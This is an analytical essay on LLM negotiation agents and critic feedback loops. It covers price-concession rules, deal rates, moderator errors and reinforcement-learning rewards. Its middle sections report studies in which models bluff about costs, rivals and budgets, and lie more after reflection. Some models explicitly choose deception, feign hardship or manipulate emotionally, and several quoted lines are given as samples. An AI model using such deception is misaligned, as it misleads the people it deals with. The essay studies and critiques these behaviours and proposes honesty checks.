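People with ACE's feedback paid an average of $299 less for the sublet than people with none, and $223 less than those with Fu-style advice. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. People with ACE's feedback also negotiated longer, for an average of 504 seconds against 402 and 363 in the other groups. Those with Fu-style advice paid $76 less than people with none, but this difference could be due to chance. The averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from about −$34 to $186, so the advice may have helped a little or not at all.

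Part of ACE's gain came from a seller that accepted prices below its own minimum. In an earlier pilot, 96 people bargained over the Honda twice, and those with ACE's feedback paid an average of $12,485 the second time. The seller's minimum was $12,500, so some sales must have been below that. The sublet prices point to the same problem. If they had all been between $7,500 and $8,100, an average of $7,528 would allow a standard deviation of no more than $127, but it was $659. A human landlord would probably have refused some of those deals.

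Because Fu-style advice had lowered the car price in their simulation with models, the designers conclude that people and language models need different kinds of feedback. A simpler explanation is that the models bargained over the same Honda again with the earlier negotiation in their prompts, while the people had to apply advice about a car to a flat. No group of people got Fu-style advice and then bargained over the car again.

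ACE's feedback also differed from the three suggestions by covering preparation, commenting on individual messages, offering rewritten versions and assessing the buyer's tone. The trial therefore shows that the feedback as a whole works better for people than three general suggestions, but not that the formulas are the reason.

### Adapting the list for a language model

The rules can be reversed for a seller. The seller's next price should stay above the midpoint between its last price and the higher of the buyer's offer and its own cost. If the lamp seller asks for $20 and the buyer offers $12, the next price should be above $16.

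Advice that suits people may not suit every model. Oh and colleagues found that Gemini-1.5-pro paid an average of $422.60 for the camera when it named the first price, $432.10 when the seller opened at $520, and $444.60 when the seller opened at $550. That supports ACE's rule about going first. But Gemini-1.5-flash paid $485.60 when it went first, more than it paid when the seller opened at either price.

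Models also make mistakes that MBA students seldom make. One GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480 for the camera, then $475, then $450, then $480 again, which the seller accepted. ACE's counteroffer rule always counts lower offers as "strong", so it would flag only the last offer as a mistake. Oh and colleagues see the mistake in the two times the buyer lowered its offer, because these reversals make its offers less believable. A list of mistakes for language models should include going back on an offer and breaking one's own limit.

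A program can check all the price rules and pass the results to the critic, which then only has to explain them. ACE had to extract prices from ordinary conversation, which its designers describe as the main difficulty in applying its price formulas. If offers are tagged, the program can read the prices directly, so even a critic that is poor at arithmetic can tell the player exactly where it conceded too much.

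## Telling a firmer price from pressure and bluff

A program that checks tagged offers can show that a seller conceded less after a critic's advice, but not whether the buyer paid more because the seller held its price or because the seller claimed that another customer was on the way. To find that out, someone has to read the messages and label what each one does.

How the seller gets the extra $2 matters once it deals with real customers. A shop could accept a seller that has learned to lower its price a dollar at a time, but if it earns the $2 by inventing costs and rival bidders, the shop is profiting from lies.

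### Five kinds of move

| Code | What the player does | Example from the lamp seller |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness | Asks for more or concedes less, with no false claim and no added pressure | "My price is still $17." |
| Persuasion about the product | Gives the other side a reason to value the item | "The shade is real linen." |
| Pressure | Makes refusal feel costly | "I close in ten minutes." |
| Bluff | Makes a claim about costs, alternatives or limits without any ground for it | "I paid $16 for it myself." |
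| Threat of harm | Declares that it will leave the other side worse off than a failed deal would | "Leave now and I'll tell the other shops you steal." |

One message can get several codes. Rapport and questions about the other side's needs fit none of the five, so they go under "other".

Coders can't tell from the transcript alone whether a player's claim about another customer is true, so they need the player's private instructions. For each claim, they should record whether the instructions support it, contradict it or don't mention it. In *LLM Rationalis?*, for example, the house-sale prompt for a seller in a strong position mentions a serious buyer who visited recently, while the prompt for a seller in a weak position mentions a recession and no other buyers. Only the first seller can truthfully say that someone else is interested in the house.

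Announcing a readiness to leave, as in "I'm prepared to walk away," counts as pressure, while refusing $15 and repeating $17 counts as firmness. Bluff here covers only claims about costs, alternatives and limits, so invented product details, such as describing a polyester shade as linen, count as persuasion, with a note that they are unsupported.

A threat of harm is a threat to do something worse than refuse to trade. "The price goes up tomorrow" doesn't count, since the buyer can still leave and be no worse off than before. In the bargaining games covered here, the only sanction is refusing to deal, so the worst a balloon seller can do to a buyer is keep the balloon. We therefore can't learn from these games whether a critic would teach harmful threats, even though the transcripts contain none. A test would need a game in which players can do damage, for example by posting a false review.

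### What the balloon players did

Fu and colleagues print ten suggestions from their critics. Four are pressure tactics: flinching at the other side's price, staying silent, creating urgency, and being ready to walk away while mentioning other buyers. Two concern the price itself (anchoring and splitting the difference), two are ways to praise the product, and two fall under "other". Fu and colleagues chose these as illustrations, so the proportions mean little, but the critics clearly recommended pressure as well as firmness.

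The players' own lines can go through the same scheme:

| Line | Before or after advice | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Seller names $18 as its lowest price, then takes $16 | Before | Bluff |
| Buyer calls $16 the highest it can go | Before | Bluff |
| Seller mentions "high quality latex" and "expert artisans" | After | Persuasion |
| Seller offers $17 to valued customers, today only | After | Pressure |
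| Seller refuses $15 and stays at $17 | After | Firmness |
| Seller adds that $15 "does not even cover my costs" | After | Bluff |
| Buyer mentions a similar balloon "at another store for $14" | After | Pressure and bluff |
| Seller calls the balloon worth $25 and asks for $20 | After | Persuasion |
| Seller offers to "split the difference" between $15 and $18 at $16.75 | After | Other (a concession) |

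The last of these is a little misleading. The midpoint between $15 and $18 is $16.50, but the seller asked for 25 cents more while calling its offer an even split.

The bluffs don't match the advice very well. The seller pleaded its costs, but its critic had suggested mentioning other buyers. The buyer cited a cheaper balloon, but its critic had only suggested looking surprised or disappointed. Both sides had also bluffed about their limits in a round before any advice, and one of those buyers never got a critic. A count of bluffs after advice therefore can't show whether the advice increased bluffing without a count from before.

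The players may have had no basis for these claims, since Fu and colleagues mention no cost, second shop or rival bidder in the instructions. A coder should check the prompts in Fu's code repository before marking any claim as a bluff.

The prices suggest, though only indirectly, that both claims were bluffs. Fu and colleagues gave all the models the same instructions, so if the seller's cost had been above $15, Claude-instant's average price before advice, $14.74, would have meant a loss. And a buyer who could get a similar balloon for $14 would have had no reason to pay $16.26, the average when GPT-3.5-turbo played both sides. This isn't proof, because models sometimes ignore costs and limits in their prompts.

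The first two prices were scripted, so any gain had to come from later moves, but it could still have come from a firmer price, pressure or bluff. The seller that got $17 conceded less and also changed its wording, and no experiment in the paper varies one while holding the other fixed.

### Whether feedback makes models bluff more

Language models invent facts in negotiations even without a feedback loop. *LLM Rationalis?* used GPT-4.1 to label the tactics in 100 house sales per model, each between two copies of the same model. OpenAI's o4-mini invented an alternative to the deal 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people in the same scenario. If these are shares of about 100 negotiations, gaps that small could be due to chance. Invented alternatives became more common when the prompts left out the description of the house and the prices of its neighbours. The balloon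 game provides even fewer facts to argue from, so it may lead to more invention than a realistic sale would.

The strongest evidence that feedback increases lying comes from a bidding game. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two models compete for a contract in 50 scenarios. GPT-4o played the client and chose between them using only their public statements. Each bidder had a private profile with its true costs, skills and deadlines. After a session, the bidder received the result and the client's feedback, then rewrote its strategy.

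Unlike in the balloon loop, the bidder reflected on its own performance, with no separate critic, and was trying to beat a competitor rather than move a price. The scenarios are also designed to reward lying. In one, neither bidder can truthfully promise what the client wants, which is an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

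One reflection had these effects when the prompts said nothing about whether deception was allowed:

| Bidder | Bids won, before → after | Turns with a falsehood, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |

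All six won more and lied in more of their turns. Like the balloon players, they were already lying before they reflected on anything. GPT-5 told at least one falsehood in 94% of its sessions at that stage.

The table doesn't show that the models won more bids because they lied more. DeepSeek's share of deceptive turns rose the most, by 20 percentage points, but its win rate rose the least. GPT-5 gained far more wins with a smaller increase in deception. The six models' average number of distinct false claims per session rose only from 3.3 to 3.7. Reflection may have improved the pitches in other ways, such as answering the client's requirements more directly, and nobody tested the new pitches with the falsehoods removed.

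The sizes of these changes are also doubtful. The "before" figures come from bids in which each side spoke once. In those bids, the win rates of the first and second bidder add up to at most 12%, although the client was told to pick one of the two. In longer debates they add up to 100%, and GPT-5 won 16% to 18% of the time as the first bidder without any reflection. Its "before" figure of 6% may therefore be too low.

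The figures for lying have a similar problem. Under Ying and colleagues' formulas, when a bidder speaks only once, the share of sessions with a falsehood must equal the share of turns with one. For GPT-5, they report 94% of sessions and 64% of turns. The direction of the change is consistent across models, but I would not rely on the exact figures.

### How far to trust an AI auditor

A second copy of GPT-4o counted the falsehoods by comparing each statement with the bidder's private profile. Two human experts checked 50 sessions. Their agreement with GPT-4o on which turns were deceptive was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their counts of false claims had a correlation of 0.89 with GPT-4o's.

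That agreement is higher than coders usually reach on negotiation tactics. In *LLM Rationalis?*, three people sorting moves into 12 categories reached a kappa of 0.67, and the average agreement between the model's labels and theirs was 0.62. The two studies used different material, but the gap is probably because it is easier to judge whether a statement contradicts the profile than whether it is rapport or strategic framing. Coders of a bargaining loop should therefore answer factual questions before they classify tactics.

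Even a reliable auditor of this kind has limits. It reads one statement at a time, so it can miss a false impression built up over several true sentences. Its instructions count any mismatch with the profile as deception, which doesn't distinguish a lie from a mistake. It also needs a profile, and Fu and colleagues report no private facts for the balloon, so it would have nothing to check the seller's claimed costs against.

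Ying and colleagues read the models' reflections to try to determine whether the models intended to deceive. After ordinary reflection, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. When asked to assess their own statements, the three models tested recognised every one that the auditor had marked as deceptive. This suggests that asking the player afterwards which of its claims were true could be a simple extra check. Self-assessment was less reliable when the researchers had encouraged the models to deceive, with Gemini admitting only 67% of its deceptive statements and Qwen 70%. Kimi excused misleading claims about its alternatives as "bluffing", which it called standard practice in competitive bargaining.

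### Asking for honesty

An obvious remedy is to tell the player or the critic not to lie. Ying and colleagues tried this with three models in ten scenarios whose rules allowed deception. Before the bidder rewrote its strategy, they advised it to win by being the best option and not to lie, because getting caught would ruin its reputation.

With the honesty advice, Gemini won every bid, and falsehoods appeared in about 40% of turns, roughly half of Gemini's 82% after ordinary reflection. But Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session, 5.3 to 5.4 with the advice compared with about 3.7 without it. Ying and colleagues interpret this rise as the greater rhetorical effort that honesty requires. However, their measure counts deceptive claims, not effort, so by their own definitions these bidders told more lies in fewer messages.

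The result shows that telling a model not to lie is a poor substitute for checking what it wrote. Since none of these bidders was honest, we can't infer from it how well an honest bidder would do.

Ying and colleagues also tested strategies developed in one scenario on nine others. Qwen won 100% of the time with a strategy developed under encouragement to deceive and 67% with one developed under the honesty advice. They conclude that deception carries over to new tasks better than honesty does. But if each scenario counts once, the difference is nine wins against six, which chance could easily produce. Models without reflection won only 11% to 22%, so even the honesty-guided strategy kept most of the gain.

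### Whether the words move the price

A critic could teach a seller to make bluffs that don't get it a better price. *LLM Rationalis?* offers a useful comparison because the same models negotiated the price of the same house once in free text and once by exchanging only numbers. The seller's minimum was $225,000 and the buyer's maximum was $235,000.

| Bargainers | Median price with words | Median price with numbers only |
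|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |

Removing every argument, plea and invented alternative changed the median price by at most $500 in a range of $10,000. This is some of the best evidence that offers matter more than wording, but it is weakened by the fact that both sides lost their words together. If a seller's pressure usually adds $1,000 and a buyer's usually takes it off again, removing both would barely change the median. In the balloon game only one side got advice, so the effects of pressure might not cancel out there.

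Opening prices have a much clearer link with the outcome. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a Salesforce paper, had models negotiate ten terms of a car purchase and randomly set how much each term mattered to each side. In 123 sedan deals, the final price very closely followed the first price proposed and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. The experiment didn't control the first prices, so this is a correlation, and something else about a negotiation may have moved both prices in the same direction.

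If the first price has this much influence, then in a game where players choose their opening prices, a critic might get larger gains through firmness alone by telling the seller to start higher.

In a second experiment, the Salesforce team had each side name something it would give up and something it wanted in return before every offer. The individual messages looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. A coder who finds that a seller's messages have become shrewder therefore can't yet draw conclusions about the price.

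### Tears over a chandelier

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. Before each message, a language-model buyer's prompt named one of seven emotional states, such as anger or sadness. An evolutionary program tried many sequences of emotions and kept those that saved the most money in the fewest turns. Between the first and fifth generations, average savings rose from 11.4% to 41.7%.

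Buyers with one fixed negative emotion also often saved more than buyers with no emotion in their prompts, against the same sellers. GPT-5-mini sellers gave way to anger and disgust, DeepSeek sellers to sadness and fear, and Gemini sellers to very little until the buyer's emotions were optimised against them. If emotional display had no effect on a model, it would be hard to explain why different sellers responded to different emotions. (Fixed negative emotions also made it more likely that the talks would fail.)

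The loop differs from a critic's in two important respects. It selected emotions rather than advice, and the buyer was already prompted to use emotional tactics to influence the seller. The evolution made this assigned form of pressure more effective but didn't originate it.

Long and colleagues also report that sellers learned to manipulate buyers. They describe sellers warning that the price would rise unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and making false claims about an item's condition or the demand for it. The optimisation they describe can't have caused this, because only the buyers evolved. The sellers got no emotional guidance and served as a fixed control. If the sellers did manipulate buyers, they did so unprompted, and without counts we can't tell how often.

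The buyers' bluffs are better documented because the transcripts include the buyers' private targets. One buyer had a target of $108 for a $120 chandelier. It offered $60 as "all I can afford", said it would have to skip meals, and then paid $100. Another offered $2,000 for a car as "literally all I have left" after medical bills, then paid $2,500.

It's unclear whether the tears or the $60 opening offer lowered the price. A second buyer of the same chandelier, with the same target, also claimed to be tight on money, but it opened at $104 and paid $108, $8 more than the first buyer. Because the first buyer both opened lower and pleaded much harder, the two transcripts can't show which made the difference. The averages have the same problem. A prompt that says "you feel angry" may change the buyer's numbers as well as its tone, and Long and colleagues didn't hold the numbers fixed.

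### Firmness or pressure?

Firmness is the simpler explanation for the balloon gains. The player's prompt included a promise to beat the last price, which is a direct instruction to hold out for more. As a buyer, GPT-3.5-turbo paid more when a seller pushed a little harder. In the house sales, models reached nearly the same prices with and without words. GPT-5's surplus also rose a good deal with a critic that had learned from offers alone.

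One reason to credit pressure is that four of the ten published suggestions call for it. In the worked example, the buyer accepted $17 in its next message after the claim about costs. The *EvoEmo* results also suggest that some models concede to emotional displays. A stronger reason is that deal rates differed widely between models that all followed OG-Narrator, the fixed price schedule of Xia, He and colleagues (2024), and chose only the words.

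These findings may be compatible. Perhaps the offers mostly determine the price, while the words determine whether the other side stays long enough to accept it. A seller who just says "$17" might lose a buyer who would have paid $17 after hearing a reason. If so, the seller's claim about its costs mattered because it made holding firm seem justified, and a true reason might have worked just as well. An experiment could test this guess.

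### An experiment that would separate them

By fixing the offers, as OG-Narrator does, researchers can compare an unadvised seller's offers with an advised seller's and vary the words separately.

Take the lamp again, with a cost of $10 for the seller and a limit of $20 for the buyer, both stated in their private prompts. The seller's prompt also lists true facts about the lamp and says that the shop closes in ten minutes and that nobody else has asked about it. First run the ordinary loop and record what the seller offers before and after advice. Suppose it typically goes from $20 to $18 to $16 before, and from $20 to $18 to $17 after, and then holds. A program now makes those offers and accepts any bid at or above its current price. The model writes the message around each offer in one of four styles:

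| | Price only | True facts about the lamp | True pressure ("I close in ten minutes") | Bluff ("I paid $16 for it") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers from before advice | 500 rounds | 500 rounds | 500 rounds | 500 rounds |
| Offers from after advice | 500 rounds | 500 rounds | 500 rounds | 500 rounds |

An auditor with the seller's private facts checks each message before it goes out, to keep bluffs out of the first three columns. Wording can still affect the price, because a persuaded buyer may accept $18 before the seller offers a lower price.

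If the seller earns more in the bottom row than in the top row even when it states only a price, the critic taught it useful firmness, and it doesn't need to lie. If the rows are alike and earnings are higher only in the right-hand column, the gain came from bluffing. The most interesting result would be for the seller to earn more in the bottom row only when it gives a reason. Comparing the third and fourth columns would then show whether the reason has to be false.

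Assuming the same $2 spread in balloon prices as before, the average prices in two cells of 500 deals each can differ by about 25 cents by chance. The averages for the two rows, with 2,000 deals each, can differ by about 12 cents. Lost deals would widen both margins. The table should also list each cell's deal rate and expected surplus alongside its average price.

This design shows which moves get a better price, but not whether a critic teaches players to bluff. Testing that requires letting the players choose their own words and offers. Half the sellers would have a real second customer who has offered $15, and the other half would be told that there is none. Both halves would play with and without a critic, and the experimenter would count how often the sellers with no second customer claim to have one. If that happens in 5% of rounds without a critic and 30% with one, the critic has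 taught them to bluff, whatever happened to the price.

The critic should also see the seller's private facts. A critic that reads only the dialogue has no information about whether other buyers exist, so its suggestion to "mention your other buyers" may be an unintentional error that becomes a lie only when the seller acts on it. Given those facts, the auditor can also remove any suggestion that requires a false claim before the seller sees it. Running the loop once with this filter and once without it would show how much honesty affects the sale price. If the seller still gets $17 with the filter, the bluffs did not raise the price.

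## Counting broken deals and what they cost

A seller that honestly earns an average price of $17 may still end up worse off, because that average leaves out every buyer who walked away. In the balloon game, deals became less common as the seller received more advice.

### Deal rates over five rounds

Fu and colleagues tracked both the deal rate and the price over their 200 runs of five rounds. They plotted the deal rates but described them in the text only by direction and rank. As sellers, all four models got a higher price after at least one round of advice, while deal rates kept falling from round to round. Better prices for buyers also came with more failed deals.

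Among buyers, GPT-4 had the best trade-off between price and closing deals. It paid the least, and it closed more deals than GPT-3.5-turbo or Claude-v1.3. Fu and colleagues don't name a seller with the best trade-off.

This can be true even though the paper's abstract links stronger models with a higher risk of breaking the deal. A strong model that keeps pushing may close fewer deals in its fifth round than in its first and still close more than a weaker model does.

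Claude-instant may have done worst as a seller. Its price stopped rising after the first round of advice. If its deal rate kept falling, it made fewer sales at the same price in each later round, and so earned less profit as long as the balloon cost less than that price.

A round can also run out of exchanges before the two sides agree. The sample command in Fu's repository seems to limit a negotiation to ten exchanges, and the paper doesn't explain what happens to one still open at that point. Walk-aways and timeouts need separate counts because a buyer who leaves at $17 has rejected the price, while a pair that reached the limit might have agreed one exchange later. Advice to concede slowly makes timeouts more likely, and the coached laptop sellers lost the most deals when each side had only five messages.

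### How the moderator's mistakes change the count

The balloon deal rates depend on labels from a GPT-3.5-turbo moderator, which was right a little over 90% of the time. It recognised deals better than breakdowns, so its labels can undercount the lost deals.

Let d be the true deal rate, s the share of real deals that the moderator labels as deals, and f the share of breakdowns that it also labels as deals. Then

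measured deal rate = s × d + f × (1 − d)

Suppose s is 95% and f is 25%, both invented figures:

| | True deal rate | Measured deal rate | Moderator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| After advice | 60% | 67% | 87% |

A fall of 30 percentage points looks like a fall of 21. Although the moderator hasn't changed, its accuracy drops too, because there are now more of the breakdowns it is bad at spotting. An accuracy figure from early games therefore may not hold for later ones.

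The same error can raise the average price. If the buyer leaves when the seller is asking $18 and the moderator calls it a deal, the records may include an $18 sale that never took place. In the bottom row, 10 of every 67 recorded deals would be false in this way.

The moderator may instead label a breakdown as ongoing, so the models keep talking until they reach the limit. If the experimenter excludes unfinished rounds, the deal rate is again too high. With 60 deals, 30 recognised breakdowns and 10 unfinished rounds, the rate is 67% instead of 60%.

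It's also unclear what the 90% measures. The moderator reads the dialogue repeatedly, about five times in a negotiation of five exchanges. If 90% were its accuracy on single labels, and its errors were independent, only 59% of such negotiations would get five correct labels. Some errors would do no harm, since a moderator that misses a deal may catch it one exchange later, but a false "deal" ends the negotiation at once.

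An experimenter can correct the count by labelling some deals and breakdowns by hand to estimate s and f, and then solving for the true rate:

d = (measured deal rate − f)/(s − f)

For the bottom row this gives (0.67 − 0.25)/(0.95 − 0.25) = 60%. The accuracy of this correction depends on the hand-labelled sample. With 100 labelled breakdowns, f could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 33%, which puts the true deal rate between 54% and 64%. The sample should include dialogues from before and after advice, because advised players write differently and the moderator may misclassify their dialogues at a different rate.

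Tagged offers avoid the problem, and so does giving players separate commands for making an offer, answering one and quitting, as Bergemann and colleagues did.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the supply-chain study, combines the two approaches. Players mark an acceptance in a separate field, and GPT-4o-mini then reads the conversation to extract the terms. As a check, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reread 300 negotiations, including all 24 that had ended without agreement. The two models agreed every time on whether there was a deal and disagreed on one payment, where a price per unit could be read as a total. Including all 24 was sensible, because a random 300 of the 2,160 negotiations would have contained only about three failures.

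### A higher average without a higher price

Even if every label were correct, the average would still have a problem. Suppose ten buyers come to a balloon seller whose cost is $10. Five will pay $15 and five will pay $17.

| Seller | Deals | Average price | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every offer | Five at $15, five at $17 | $16 | $60 |
| Refuses $15 | Five at $17 | $17 | $35 |

The average rises by $1 even though no buyer pays more than before, because the seller has turned away five people who were each worth $5 to it.

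The balloon buyer's behaviour varies by chance, so it may give up at $15 in some rounds and go to $17 in others. A firmer seller could lose the cheap rounds and keep the expensive ones. How much of the measured gains could this explain? Assume that prices before advice follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2, then remove the cheapest deals until the average has risen by the measured amount:

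| Seller | Gain after the critic's advice | Share of deals that must disappear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | $0.77 | 22% |
| Claude-instant | $1.24 | 38% |
| Claude-v1.3 | $1.58 | 50% |

These are minimum figures under that assumption, because real breakdowns would also remove some of the expensive deals. Losing half of all deals after one round of advice would be drastic, so Claude-v1.3 probably got more out of some buyers. GPT-3.5-turbo's gain is less certain, because losing one deal in four or five could account for the whole 77 cents. Fu and colleagues give no deal rates for these 500-game tests.

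They also plotted how often each price occurred before and after advice, which is more useful than an average if the bars count games out of 500. In the example with ten buyers, the $15 bar disappears and the $17 bar stays at five. If the seller had persuaded the $15 buyers to pay $17, the $17 bar would have grown to ten. But if the bars show shares of completed deals, the two cases look the same, because the $17 bar goes from 50% to 100% in both.

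### How many deals a seller can afford to lose

Let the average price rise from p₀ to p₁ while the number of deals falls from D₀ to D₁, in the same number of rounds. With a cost of c, the seller's total surplus goes from D₀(p₀ − c) to D₁(p₁ − c). It comes out ahead only if

D₁/D₀ > (p₀ − c)/(p₁ − c)

The right-hand side is the share of the former deals that must survive. In the example above, that share is 6/7, or 86%, but only half survived. For the lamp seller whose price rose from $15 to $17, it was 5/7, or 71%. Multiplying this by a 95% deal rate gives the break-even rate of 68% given earlier.

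The seller's total surplus is the number of deals times the average surplus per deal, whether the price rose because the seller persuaded buyers to pay more or because it turned away buyers who offered less.

For the balloon sellers, the answer depends on a cost that Fu and colleagues don't give:

| Seller | Average price | Must survive at a cost of $0 | At $10 | At $14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | $16.26 → $17.03 | 95% | 89% | 75% |
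| Claude-instant | $14.74 → $15.98 | 92% | 79% | 37% |
| Claude-v1.3 | $15.40 → $16.98 | 91% | 77% | 47% |

If a third of the deals fell through, all three sellers would be worse off if each balloon cost them $10, but both Claude models would be better off if it cost $14. At the $14 cost, Claude-instant would have earned only 74 cents a balloon before the advice, so it had little to lose from a refusal. Without a cost and a deal rate for each round, nobody can calculate whether the advice raised profits.

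The cost in this formula is the seller's reservation price, the lowest price it would accept, which may differ from what it paid for the balloon. If the balloon will be flat by morning and no one else will buy it before then, the cost is zero, and GPT-3.5-turbo's advice would have to preserve 95% of the deals. If the seller expects the next customer to pay $15, the cost is about $15, and preserving 62% would be enough.

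If a buyer with a limit of v used to pay p₀ and now pays p₁, it must keep a share (v − p₀)/(v − p₁) of its deals to break even. For example, a buyer with a limit of $20 whose price falls from $16.26 to $15.76 has to keep 88% of its deals.

Later rounds of advice are harder to justify than early ones. If a deal used to earn the player S and now earns g more, the share that must survive is S/(S + g). As a run continues, S grows and g usually shrinks, so the player can afford to lose fewer and fewer deals for each further gain. Here is a run with invented figures:

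| Round | Average price | Deal rate | Expected surplus at a cost of $10 | At a cost of $14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16.00 | 95% | $5.70 | $1.90 |
| 2 | $17.00 | 88% | $6.16 | $2.64 |
| 3 | $17.50 | 80% | $6.00 | $2.80 |
| 4 | $17.80 | 72% | $5.62 | $2.74 |
| 5 | $18.00 | 65% | $5.20 | $2.60 |

The price rises with each round, but this seller should stop after one round of advice if the item costs it $10, and after two if the item costs $14. At $10, the seller does worse in the fifth round than with no advice. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off in their conclusion and suggest that future work optimise the overall gain over several rounds.

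Small experiments can't locate these break-even points precisely. With 200 runs, a fall in the deal rate from 90% to 80% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The true share of surviving deals could then be anywhere from about 81% to 97%, which is too wide a range to tell whether it is above or below a threshold of 89%.

### Models trained on surplus

In the balloon loop, the player tries to get a better price than last time. In reinforcement learning, a failed deal can count as zero, which should in principle discourage a player from driving everyone away. Two studies from April 2026 tested this, with quite different results.

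In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a Qwen3-30B buyer practised on 802 products from the Amazon price data collected for *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*. Its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. Going over budget brought a negative reward. Each training step used 512 negotiations, and the buyer's behaviour went through four phases:

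| Training steps | First offer | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Dropped sharply from close to the budget | – |
| 12–20 | So low that sellers refused to deal | Lowest of the whole run |
| 20–30 | Rose slightly | Recovered |
| 30–60 | Fell again | Held at about 90% |

During the deadlock, the average reward stopped rising because failed negotiations, which scored zero, offset the few excellent deals. That gave the buyer an incentive to soften its opening offers. By the end of this phase, it had played roughly 10,000 negotiations. A player coached by the critic in the balloon game gets only five and faces no stated penalty for a failed sale, so it could easily reach the same deadlock and never leave it.

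After training, the buyer did far better on 128 products it had not practised on:

| Buyer | Deal rate | Share of surplus in deals | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 73% | 24% | 18% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 92% | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 92% | 44% | 40% |

The seller in this test was the model the buyer had trained against. GPT-5.4 was a tougher seller, and the trained buyer closed only 75% of its deals with it, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91%. But the trained buyer took 41% of the surplus per deal and GPT-5.4 took 18%. By the break-even rule, it needed to close 45% as many deals as GPT-5.4 to come out ahead, and it closed 82% as many. (The study lists the same figures as average rewards, which can't be right if failed deals count as zero, but the trained buyer leads on either reading.)

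The researchers attribute the recovery to persuasion. In their example, a trained buyer with $56 to spend on a cologne opened at $10, moved to $25, and got it for $30 after claiming it could go no higher. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and paid the full $56. Because the trained buyer changed its offers as well as its words, the example can't show that persuasion kept the seller negotiating. The trained buyer was also bluffing about its limit, and the reward did not discourage bluffing.

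Bergemann and colleagues trained their two Qwen3 models with rewards after the imitation stage described earlier. Each cell below multiplies the deal rate by the share of the surplus in completed deals, against GPT-4.1:

| Model and role | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, seller | 97% × 39% = 38% | 49% × 58% = 29% | 99% × 40% = 40% |
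| Larger model, buyer | 97% × 23% = 23% | 72% × 45% = 32% | 96% × 22% = 21% |
| Smaller model, seller | 80% × 33% = 26% | 70% × 61% = 43% | 78% × 32% = 25% |
| Smaller model, buyer | 70% × 22% = 16% | 86% × 41% = 35% | 70% × 20% = 14% |

Imitation trained the models to hold out for better terms, and reinforcement learning trained them to close deals. Either could help or hurt. After imitation, the larger model lost deals in both roles, but it fell below the break-even rate only as a seller. It needed to keep 68% of its former deals as a seller and kept 51%, while as a buyer it needed to keep 52% and kept 74%. The later push towards closing therefore helped the larger model as a seller but erased most or all of the gains in the other three combinations of model and role. Imitation had the same effects against o3-mini, which neither model had trained against, and again only the larger model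 as a seller came out behind.

The smaller buyer got better terms and closed more deals after imitation. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that it had been too weak to negotiate coherently and that the examples taught it the basics. A poor bargainer can improve easily without losing deals, as did the buyers that followed a fixed price schedule in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*.

Conceding quickly does not guarantee a deal either. In the five-model tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest among the buyers and had the smallest share of the surplus (24%) and the lowest deal rate (86%). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest deal rate of any seller (92%), but its large share of each deal gave it the second-best overall result.

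Rewards made the Qwen3-30B buyer tougher but made the models in Bergemann and colleagues' study softer. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this softening to the surplus part of their reward, which gave no points for walking away, but that can't be the full explanation because the Qwen3-30B buyer got none for it either. The Qwen3-30B buyer was penalised for overspending, while their models faced no direct penalty for a loss-making deal. Up to 1.5 of their 2.5 possible points also came from well-formed commands and consistent offers, and they penalised the models for drifting far from their starting behaviour. The opponents differed as well. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so the cause remains open.

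### Agreement rates against a theoretical benchmark

Even perfect bargainers would lose some deals when each side hides its limit, so it helps to know how many. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* provides such a benchmark for contracts between a manufacturer and a retailer. Only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low, and the two bargain over a quantity and a payment. The benchmark is the outcome game theory gives for two players who reason perfectly about their own interests and each other's private information.

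Nine models each played both sides against themselves, 2,160 times in all. The strongest group consists of GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max.

| | Agreement rate | Offers needed | Share of possible surplus achieved | Contracts that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | – |
| Strongest models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle group | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
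| Weakest group | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Overall, 98.9% of the negotiations ended in agreement. The rules made agreement more likely, because every pair had a profitable contract available and no player could leave before an offer was accepted or the limit of ten offers was reached. This rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a balloon buyer who can leave will reach a deal.

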